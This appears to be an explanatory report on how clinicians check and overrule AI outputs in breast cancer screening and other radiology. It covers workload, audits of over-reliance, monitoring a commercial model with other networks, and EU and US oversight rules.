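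Earlier images also help readers dismiss false alarms. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two models had placed in their most suspicious 5%, although none of the women developed cancer over the following screening rounds. The radiologists rated 93.3% of the mammograms as clearly negative when they had earlier images, compared with 58.3% when they didn't. But the radiologists knew that every woman was healthy, so the study can't show how often consulting earlier images would lead a reader to dismiss a real cancer.

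About 70% of the marks in that review were on calcifications alone. These specks of calcium are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. Twelve of the 21 arbitrators who answered Warren and colleagues' survey also said that Google's model marked calcifications too readily. Readers find some false marks easier to reject than others. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers corrected 63% of the model's false marks on large benign calcifications, 46% on small ones and 21% on benign masses.

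The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the model's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. This adds little, because people who have just rejected an assessment are likely to say they were dissatisfied with it. Of the 21 arbitrators, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the model in general.

### The workload of compulsory review

A rule that a person must review the model's recalls guarantees a second look, but it also creates work. The increase at Warren and colleagues' two centres depended on what each already sent to arbitration:

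| | Cases that go to arbitration | Human arm | AI arm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | Disagreements only | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre 2 | Every recall | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

The model's recall rate was similar at both centres. Arbitration increased less at centre 2 because its human readers were already referring far more cases. The model still saved time because it replaced one of the two routine reads. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a routine read, Warren and colleagues estimated savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2.

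The work left for readers is harder. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 involved women without cancer, about 14 for every one that involved a woman with cancer. A hospital with plenty of staff for routine reads but few who can arbitrate might not benefit from trading routine reads for arbitrations.

The workload rises further if the model is used in addition to both human readers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Any examination with the model's highest risk score went to the consensus conference, whatever the two radiologists thought. Cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838. The unit found 10 more cancers as a result, or one for every 86 additional discussions.

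Some of those discussions may have been avoidable. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among the top-scoring cases in which the software had marked only calcifications with a regional score below 75. This suggests that a hospital's reviewers could skip certain marks without missing many cancers, but the researchers identified the pattern afterwards, so the rule would need testing on new women.

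### Reviewing what only the model found

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women during live screening in Aberdeen, Scotland. All the women had ordinary double reading without AI. Senior readers then reviewed those whom only the model would have recalled, and were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

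The senior readers did 1,345 of these extra reviews and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of those 11 were recalled because of the model's marks even though an earlier arbitration review had decided against it.

A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch:

| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
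| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine read, which averages 59 seconds. A reviewer could dismiss a mark in 20 seconds without being careless, because each review covered one to three marked areas, often with an earlier mammogram for comparison. Reviewers also found three of the 11 cancers within 30 seconds. Longer reviews led to recall more often, probably because doubtful cases take more discussion. Review time alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a reader took a mark seriously.

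Reviewers most often dismissed a case because the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram (53.6% of the 1,290 dismissed cases). In other cases, the area had benign features (30.2%), the model had marked calcium in a blood vessel (7.0%), the patient had had previous surgery (2.6%), or doctors had already investigated the area (1.6%). Reviewers saw no lesion in only 2.4%. They could therefore usually explain why they disagreed with the model, but the study doesn't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how often they were right.

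A similar review elsewhere in the NHS had a very different result. AuntMinnieEurope reported on an evaluation of 9,547 cases. The model favoured recall for 13.6% of women, while double reading recalled 3.2%. When readers reviewed 1,135 cases that only the model had flagged, they recalled one woman. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports that she did not have cancer and that human readers had found eight cancers the model missed.

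At GEMINI's rates, 1,135 reviews would have led to about 46 recalls and the detection of nine cancers. The model at the second site may have produced worse flags, or its reviewers may have been less willing to act on them. Only following up the women whose flags were dismissed could show which.

### The German safety net

Eisemann and colleagues studied a safety net in Germany that can show radiologists an alert on an examination they have just called normal. Radiologists can accept or reject each alert, and they accepted 48% of the 2,233 they saw.

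Examinations with accepted alerts then went to a consensus conference, and only about half led to recall. Of the 541 women recalled, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts.

Finding them may not have helped every woman. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and might never cause harm. Likewise, radiologists who rejected alerts may have missed some cancers that needed treatment and spared some women treatment they did not need.

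The 48% also leaves out radiologists who avoided the alerts. Many used the AI viewer for the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the others. The AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and notes made in it were hard to show to colleagues who used different software. In the control group, neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer, so neither could check the flag on another 3,140 examinations with scores high enough to trigger the safety net.

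The table compares the safety net with the other reviews. For Lehnen and colleagues, it counts only the additional discussions and recalls.

| | Extra reviews per 1,000 women | Reviews that led to recall | Cancers per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 124 | 4.1% | 8 |
| Health Imaging's NHS site | 119 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 56 | 17% | 12 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 9 | 24% | 91 |

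Readers overruled the model less often in programmes where it flagged a smaller share of cases. The programmes used different models and procedures, so the flagging threshold can't explain all of the variation. But reviewers have better reason to agree with a system that flags only the most suspicious cases, so an overruling rate means little without the flag rate.

GEMINI provides a fairer comparison because it estimated the effect of a stricter threshold using the same model, women and reviewers. Reviews would have fallen from 1,345 to 896 and recalls from 55 to 45, and the reviewers would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, likewise concludes that AI's effect on recall rates appears to depend on the threshold and on how programmes settle disagreements, not on the algorithm.

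### Critical checking or lost cancers

Experts may be examining the marks and recognising the harmless ones, which spares healthy women unnecessary tests, or they may be discounting the model's findings and missing cancers that only it had found. Xi and Golden, writing for Google, favour the second explanation for the 93 overruled cancers, saying that panels "mistakenly overruled" the model. They call for research on building trust and explaining the model's results.

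The main support for the first interpretation is how well readers judged the marks they could assess. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators removed about three-quarters of the model's false recalls but very few of the cancers found at that screen. In GEMINI, 20% of the women recalled after the extra review had cancer, close to the 21.9% for routine recalls at the same centre. The senior readers therefore seem to have judged the model's marks by roughly their usual standard.

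The best evidence for the second reading comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the consensus panel's decisions according to who had flagged the mammogram:

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
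| Model and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the model | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Both radiologists and the model | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel recalled women flagged by one radiologist alone three times as often as women flagged only by the model. Yet 1,000 flags from the model alone led to about 10 cancer diagnoses, compared with about five for 1,000 flags from one radiologist alone. The panel also recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists, but not the model, had flagged, although very few of them had cancer. The panel seems to have trusted the radiologists too much, the model too little, or both.

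These averages can't prove that the panel should have recalled more of the women flagged by the model. If the flags included a few obvious cancers and many obvious false alarms, a low recall rate with a high yield would be correct. Whether the panel recalled too few depends on how many of the dismissed women had cancer, which the trial's researchers planned to assess with interval-cancer data. They also acknowledge that the panel may have recalled fewer of the flagged women because the signs were harder for a radiologist to see, not because it mistrusted the model.

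Some extra suspicion of a model can be useful. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers corrected 19.1% of wrong first opinions when they knew whether each came from a person or a model, and 13.6% when they did not. They corrected the model's errors more often than colleagues' errors, mainly because they removed more of its false alarms. The same suspicion could be harmful when the model has correctly marked a faint cancer.

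On balance, the evidence supports critical checking for visible findings, but it leaves open how many of the extra cancers the model detects could be caught in practice. Warren and colleagues had follow-up that the other studies lack, but among the 84 cancers with a known location where readers overruled the model, they could confirm that the model's mark was correct and complete in only 44. More trust in the model would have helped only some of those women and would also have led to more false recalls.

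### What an unconfirmed mark should count for

Readers sometimes see nothing suspicious in a marked area where the woman does have cancer. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 interval cancers and found that a commercial model had correctly marked 16 of them on the screening images. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer was judged that only 10 of the 16 had been visible enough to offer a realistic chance of earlier diagnosis. In the other six, they saw nothing at the marked site that justified a recall.

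A mark can also be an early sign of risk. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* found that AI scores were already higher in the affected breast four to six years before the cancer was detected. So when a reader does not confirm a mark, the probability of cancer falls, but it is still higher than after an ordinary normal mammogram.

Warren and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the cancer risk that remains after a recall is overruled. Arbitrators overruled the model's recall of 2,400 women, and 93 of them (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. That is more than four times the rate among all the women whom the AI arm did not recall, which was about 0.8%.

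Readers should give the area a model marks less weight than the recall. If the 84 cancers with known locations are typical, only about 2% of the overruled recalls had a cancer in a marked area. A reader who finds nothing suspicious in the marked area should therefore search the rest of both breasts before dismissing the case.

The AI arm recalled about 1,780 women after arbitration. Also recalling the 2,400 women with unconfirmed marks would more than double that number, to nearly 4,200. This would find at most 93 more cancers, and probably fewer, because follow-up tests might not find a cancer that was barely visible or not yet there.

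Whether that is worthwhile is partly a value judgement. In the earlier example, recall made sense above a probability of about 2% if a missed cancer was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and above 9% if it was 10 times as bad. A risk of 3.9% would therefore justify recall under the first weighting but not the second.

The reader's reason for rejecting a mark should also affect the decision. Calcium in a blood vessel or a known surgical scar explains the mark and leaves little reason for concern. "No change since the last mammogram" is weaker evidence, and "nothing visible" doesn't explain the mark. If only the rejection is recorded, all of these cases look equally safe.

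Warren and colleagues suggest an earlier follow-up or another kind of imaging for some women, as a middle option between recall and dismissal. O'Hare reports that their co-author Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist, expects the arbitration results to help researchers in EDITH, a British trial at 30 sites, decide how to handle cases that a model marks as positive and a person marks as negative.

In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invited women in Sweden who had a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned MRI scans to half of those who agreed to take part. Among the 559 women scanned, doctors found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000. MRI can show cancers that don't show on a mammogram, so nobody had to confirm a mark on the original image first.

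This study did not directly test what to do after a recall is overruled. The score combined suspicious signs with a woman's underlying risk and the chance that dense tissue was hiding a cancer, so a high score did not always mean the model had found something. Only 34% of the invited women agreed to take part. The 2024 results cover only the cancers that MRI detected, not whether finding them reduced the number of advanced cancers later.

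## How a hospital can arrange and measure checking

How often staff check a model's output depends on the display, the workload and who has the job of responding, so a hospital can't learn its own rate from published studies. To arrange the checking, it needs to decide what each flag triggers and whether clinicians read the images before or after they see the output, and to name the person who must act. It then needs to log what happens and audit the results to measure how often staff check.

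### What each improvement is worth: an invented example

Suppose a model misreads 60 of 10,000 examinations, and an uncertainty flag marks 45 of those errors. Clinicians recheck 80% of the flagged errors and 30% of the unflagged ones, and correct 70% of the errors they recheck. They therefore correct 45 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 25.2 flagged errors and 15 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 3.15 unflagged ones. That is about 28 of the 60 errors, or 47%, although the flag marked 75% of them.

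The table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Errors corrected | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 47% |
| The flag marks all 60 errors | 33.6 | 56% |
| Clinicians recheck every flagged error | 34.7 | 58% |
| Clinicians recheck 60% of unflagged errors | 31.5 | 53% |
| Clinicians correct 90% of the errors they recheck | 36.5 | 61% |
| Clinicians recheck only 40% of flagged errors | 15.8 | 26% |
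| Clinicians recheck no unflagged errors | 25.2 | 42% |

Even a perfect flag would leave 26 errors uncorrected. Some of these changes also require far more work than others. If the flag marks 1,000 examinations, doubling the recheck rate on the other 9,000 would add about 2,700 rechecks and correct three more errors.

Rechecking can also introduce errors. Of the 1,000 flagged examinations, the model got 955 right. If clinicians recheck 80% of these and wrongly overrule 2% of those they recheck, they add 15 errors. If they also wrongly overrule 0.2% of the correct, unflagged results they recheck, they add another five. The net reduction falls from 28 errors to about eight. If the flag marked 2,000 examinations but caught no more errors, clinicians would correct 28 errors and add 36, leaving more errors than the model makes alone.

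Clinicians wrongly overrule AI models often enough that hospitals need to count these cases separately. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultants and a model disagreed in 319 readings, and the model was right in 174 of them. Only the model called the case positive in 236 of the 319, and 157 of those were cancers. The test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening list does, so the rate won't apply to routine work.

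### Decide what each flag triggers

The possible responses to each kind of flag fail in different ways:

| Flag | What it could trigger | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Input flag | No result until staff supply the images or a clinician reads the case | Patients with neither a result nor an appointment |
| Uncertainty flag | Ordinary reading with the output hidden, or the output with a warning | Clinicians call more flagged cases normal than they would have without the flag |
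| Finding flag | A compulsory decision on the marked area, with a reason | Disease turns up later in cases that clinicians dismissed |

For uncertainty flags, the main choice is whether to hide the flagged output. Hiding it ensures that the clinician forms an opinion without it, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment this helped overall only if more than roughly 38% of the hidden predictions were wrong. If a smaller share of a hospital's flagged predictions are wrong, the hospital could show the output after the clinician has recorded an opinion.

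The software that delivers a flag can change the flag's meaning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest xray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals* describes a study in which the researchers stressed that staff should treat "uncertain" results as alerts to review the image, not as negatives. A worklist that shows only "positive" and "not positive" would hide the difference between uncertain and negative results. Before the tool goes live, the hospital should send one test case for each kind of result through its own systems and check what appears on the clinician's screen.

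Hospitals that use several AI products also need each flag to mean the same thing across them. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes three tools used on one chest CT. One writes to the image archive, another posts a score in its own worklist, and the third needs a separate login, and each defines "urgent" differently. The article's main source founded a company that sells a solution to this problem, but a hospital can easily check whether the description matches its own systems.

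### Choose whether the clinician reads first

A clinician who reads the images before seeing the AI output forms an independent opinion, and the hospital gets a record of it. But this adds a step to every case, which busy staff may learn to click through. Showing the output first saves that step, and the hospital has to show it first when the flag is meant to move urgent cases up the queue.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students diagnosed arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, recording an answer before and after seeing a model's output. The first answers were 60.4% accurate, the same as in a session without AI, so recording an answer first did not itself change performance. Comparing the two sets of answers showed that, after seeing the output, students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong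 ones. If recording a first answer is too slow for every case, a hospital could require it for a random tenth of them.

In practice, slow software may mean that clinicians judge the image before they see the AI result. Antonopoulos reported in RSNA's conference newspaper in 2025 that only one in five AI results was available before reporting, across nearly 400,000 examinations at 20 Swiss imaging centres. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a study of a fracture tool in an emergency department, found that results came about eight minutes late or appeared only after staff closed and reopened the image. By then a clinician may already have made the decision and asked a senior colleague.

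Hospitals can use time stamps to detect two kinds of failure. If AI outputs regularly arrive after the clinician has signed the report, nobody is using them to make the decision. If provisional answers take two seconds and never change, staff are probably not reading the images first.

### Name who must act

When a flag goes to a whole department, everyone may assume that a colleague has dealt with it. Each kind of flag should be assigned to a role on the rota, with a deadline and a substitute. The clinician already reading the case needs the least time to check a flag, because the images are open, but may defend a first opinion. A second reader brings a fresh view but needs more time. Assignment seems to work, as it did for the rejected images in Dow and colleagues' study.

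Someone also has to be responsible for flags that arrive after the report. The usual signs that this isn't working are flags still open at the end of a shift and flags that someone closed without opening the images.

The person named to check a flag needs a useful way to follow it up. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes two models that estimate heart function from X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. An abnormal prediction raises a flag in the worklist, a clinician reviews the result beside the images, and the patient has an ultrasound of the heart to confirm the prediction. The ultrasound provides evidence that the model didn't have. The clinician also rates the model, and the system logs the rating, which helps with monitoring but doesn't show whether the clinician looked at the images.

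### Keep a log that can show checking

| Field | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flag shown | Kind of flag, time, software version, cut-off | A flag may exist in the system without reaching the screen |
| Result opened | Who opened it, and when | Opening a result is not the same as reading it |
| Images reopened | Which images, and whether before or after the flag | A clinician with the images already open has no need to reopen them |
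| Time spent | Seconds from flag to decision, with interruptions marked | Hard cases take longer anyway |
| Decision before and after | Both decisions, and the reason for any change | A hasty first answer makes the second look like a correction |
| Final diagnosis | Its source and date, and whether that person saw the output | A report written with the output in view is not independent |

Small choices about which log data to keep can hide the checking a hospital wants to measure. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* took reading times for chest X-rays from a hospital's image system, which hid the AI results in September and November 2021 and showed them in October and December. Other hospitals could easily copy this monthly switching. The researchers discarded readings longer than 51 seconds because an interruption might explain them. That is reasonable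 for estimating normal reading time, but in a study of checking it could remove the most careful second looks.

### What published logs show

The most detailed log study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), covers flags that mark a finding. It examined a commercial tool that looks for pulmonary embolism on CT scans at a large American health system. When the tool finds a clot, it shows an orange alert with a preview of the key image and a heat map of the suspicious area. The log recorded whether the radiologist's cursor hovered over that image. Among 148 radiologists, the median radiologist hovered over it for 32% of alerts.

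Radiologists may still have checked the other 68%. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived when the case was already open, so many radiologists could have been looking at the full scan and seen the clot themselves. The log also recorded every hover as lasting one minute, probably because of rounding, so hover times can't be used to judge how closely anyone looked.

The researchers then divided radiologists into four groups by how often they hovered over the key image before signing:

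| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement when the tool found a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The first and last groups agreed with the tool equally often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and the last group examined them critically. This is plausible, but the log can't confirm it without an independent diagnosis. Without one, it is also unclear why radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking.

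Follow-up scans help only a little in judging whether a radiologist was right to reject a tool's positive result. Among patients with a rejected result who had another scan within 30 days, 31% had a clot that both the radiologist and the tool reported on the later scan. The published percentages fit a group of just 26 patients, and some of those clots could have formed after the first scan.

Surveying staff is easier than logging what they do, but it measures only what they report. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, radiologists reported using AI results for 82.5% of the chest X-rays they handled in a day, and other doctors for 45.9%. "Using" a result could mean anything from a glance to a careful comparison.

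No published log study appears to report how often clinicians open or act on an uncertainty flag, so a hospital that installs one will have no outside figure to compare its own rate with.

### Audit with known errors and random re-reading

A log records what clinicians did, but a hospital needs an audit to find the errors that nobody noticed. One way to do this is to have clinicians use the usual display to read past cases in which the model was wrong and later evidence settled the diagnosis. The hospital then counts how often they follow the model. The cases should include both missed disease and false alarms, some flagged and some not.

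A separate test session is the safer way to present cases with planted errors, although people behave differently when they know every case is a test. Placing the cases in the ordinary worklist is more realistic, but the hospital must tell staff beforehand that test cases will appear and keep the resulting reports out of patients' records. With either method, each clinician sees only a small number of planted errors. If a clinician follows the model on five of 20, the true rate could be from 9% to 49%, so the results are better for judging how the hospital arranges checking than for ranking individual clinicians.

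Known errors cover only the kinds of mistake the hospital has already found. To find others, a clinician who has seen neither the output nor the report should re-read a random sample of unflagged examinations. In the invented example, the 9,000 unflagged examinations include 15 errors, or one in 600. A hospital that re-read 600 would find one error on average, but it would find none more than a third of the time. It can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where errors are more likely, such as among examinations with scores near the operating point or images from a new scanner. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

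### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

A hospital can measure over-reliance only if it knows when the model was wrong. If it treats the final report as the truth, and the radiologist who wrote the report had seen the model's output, measured over-reliance will always be zero. Any wrong result the radiologist followed will also be in the report, so the hospital will count the model as correct.

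An independent reference can distort the figure in the other direction, because when a model is rarely wrong, a few mistakes in the reference can outnumber the model's own. In another invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 examinations. The model is wrong in 10 and the radiologist follows it in four, so true over-reliance is 40%. Suppose the reference diagnosis is also wrong in 1% of the other 990, or about 10 examinations, and the radiologist and the model agreed on the right answer in all of them. The audit would count these as model errors that the radiologist followed, and report over-reliance of 14 in 20, or 70%.

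Baltay and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in real data. They scored the students' answers against a public dataset's labels and then against the judgement of a radiologist and two trainees, who considered 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify.

| Reference | Images | Answers counted as over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels | All 50 | 15.6% |
| Public labels | The 27 clear ones | 11.4% |
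| Panel | The 27 clear ones | 7.8% |

The last drop came from only five images, which were healthy according to the public labels but arthritic according to the panel. The students' answers stayed the same. The model had reported arthritis on three of the images, so 101 answers that agreed with it no longer counted as over-reliance. It had reported no arthritis on the other two, so 51 answers that agreed with it now counted.

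The panel's labels weren't necessarily better, because its members often disagreed on the grade before they discussed the images. A hospital should therefore allow "indeterminate" as a reference diagnosis and report its results with and without those cases. Experts should review both the apparent failures and a sample of the answers that looked correct, because reviewing only the failures can only improve the staff's measured performance.

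### Monitoring a commercial model with other models

Some products give no uncertainty flag, and the hospital can't access their internal workings to calculate one. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a flag that needs only a yes or no from the product being checked. They trained five other networks to detect bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared commercial model on 2,919 head CTs.

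| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five monitors agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one monitor disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The commercial model was wrong in 35% of cases when at least one monitor disagreed and in 9% when all five agreed, so disagreement is a useful warning. But every monitor made the same mistake in 138 of the model's 592 errors (23%), including 117 missed bleeds, according to the published counts. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

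The proposed flag would catch fewer than 454 errors because it tolerates some disagreement. When the commercial model reports no bleed, the system signals low confidence only if all five monitors disagree with it. Reviewing flagged cases helps more when bleeds are more common. If 30% of patients have a bleed, review raises accuracy by a relative 3.4%, and 1.1% of cases are reviewed unnecessarily. If 5% have one, the gain falls to 0.41%, and unnecessary reviews rise to 1.4% of cases.

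No clinicians took part, and these gains assume that radiologists correct every flagged error. At the rates in the first invented example, radiologists would correct 56% of the flagged errors. The monitors also need labelled scans for training. Fang and colleagues used 18,370, although the benefit levelled off after about 10,000. A hospital with enough labelled scans could also track the monitors' agreement over time, since a sudden change may mean that the commercial model, the scanners or the patients have changed.

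### Predicting when the radiologist will disagree

*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposes directing radiologists' attention to the findings on which they are likely to disagree with the model. If such a finding is serious, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report. If the system predicts that the radiologist will agree a finding is present, it adds the finding to the report automatically, and the radiologist can remove it.

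Sanchez and colleagues started from real records of a chest X-ray tool at a hospital in Vietnam, covering 9,775 patients. The final report differed from the model's output 6.5% of the time on average across findings, although the average in the paper's table is 5.3%. They simulated a system for predicting these disagreements by randomly marking 80% of disagreements and 3% of agreements. They estimated that the design would cut radiologists' work by 4.8%, using their own guesses for how long each action takes.

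The saving in work depends on rarely marking agreements by mistake. Out of 1,000 findings, about 65 would be disagreements and 935 agreements. Marking 3% of the agreements adds 28 unnecessary questions, and marking 10% adds 94. In the simulation, marking 10% increased work by 12% instead of reducing it.

A more basic problem is that disagreement is not the same as error. One radiologist, working with the tool's output on screen, supplied more than 99% of the records. Any model error they accepted would count as agreement. A predictor trained on such records could learn to predict agreement on similar errors and add those errors to future reports automatically, which would build automation bias into the system. The study offers a useful design and workload estimate, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict disagreement or that predicting it makes reports more accurate.

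### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 14 of the AI Act is the European Union's main rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must be provided to users in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, detect unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Article 14 doesn't require an uncertainty value for each case. Article 13 covers what the provider must disclose, such as the system's expected accuracy.

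These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, amended the Act. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products will now start to apply on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had asked for medical technology to follow its own sector's rules instead, but its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that devices stay under the high-risk requirements.

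That could still change. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal to revise the medical device rules would go further and exempt devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. A progress report from the Council of the EU says Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

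Even when fully in force, Article 14 would not guarantee that anyone checks an image. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias, and will be hard to enforce because it asks for awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Article's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A log of errors that staff caught is better evidence of meeting that aim than a certificate from a course on automation bias.

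In the United States, the FDA reviews the product, and its guidance documents are nonbinding recommendations. Fang and colleagues described an FDA proposal in 2025 to evaluate AI devices throughout their use as well as before approval. Manufacturers can also get FDA approval in advance for planned updates through a predetermined change control plan. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) found that neither these plans nor the AI Act defined how large a drop in performance counts as a deterioration. It recommends that models come with methods for estimating confidence in each prediction, but reports no rule requiring them.

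Both accounts predate late 2026, so a US hospital should check the FDA's current guidance before it buys. If it wants an uncertainty flag on each case and the time stamps needed to audit how clinicians respond to it, it should write both into the contract.
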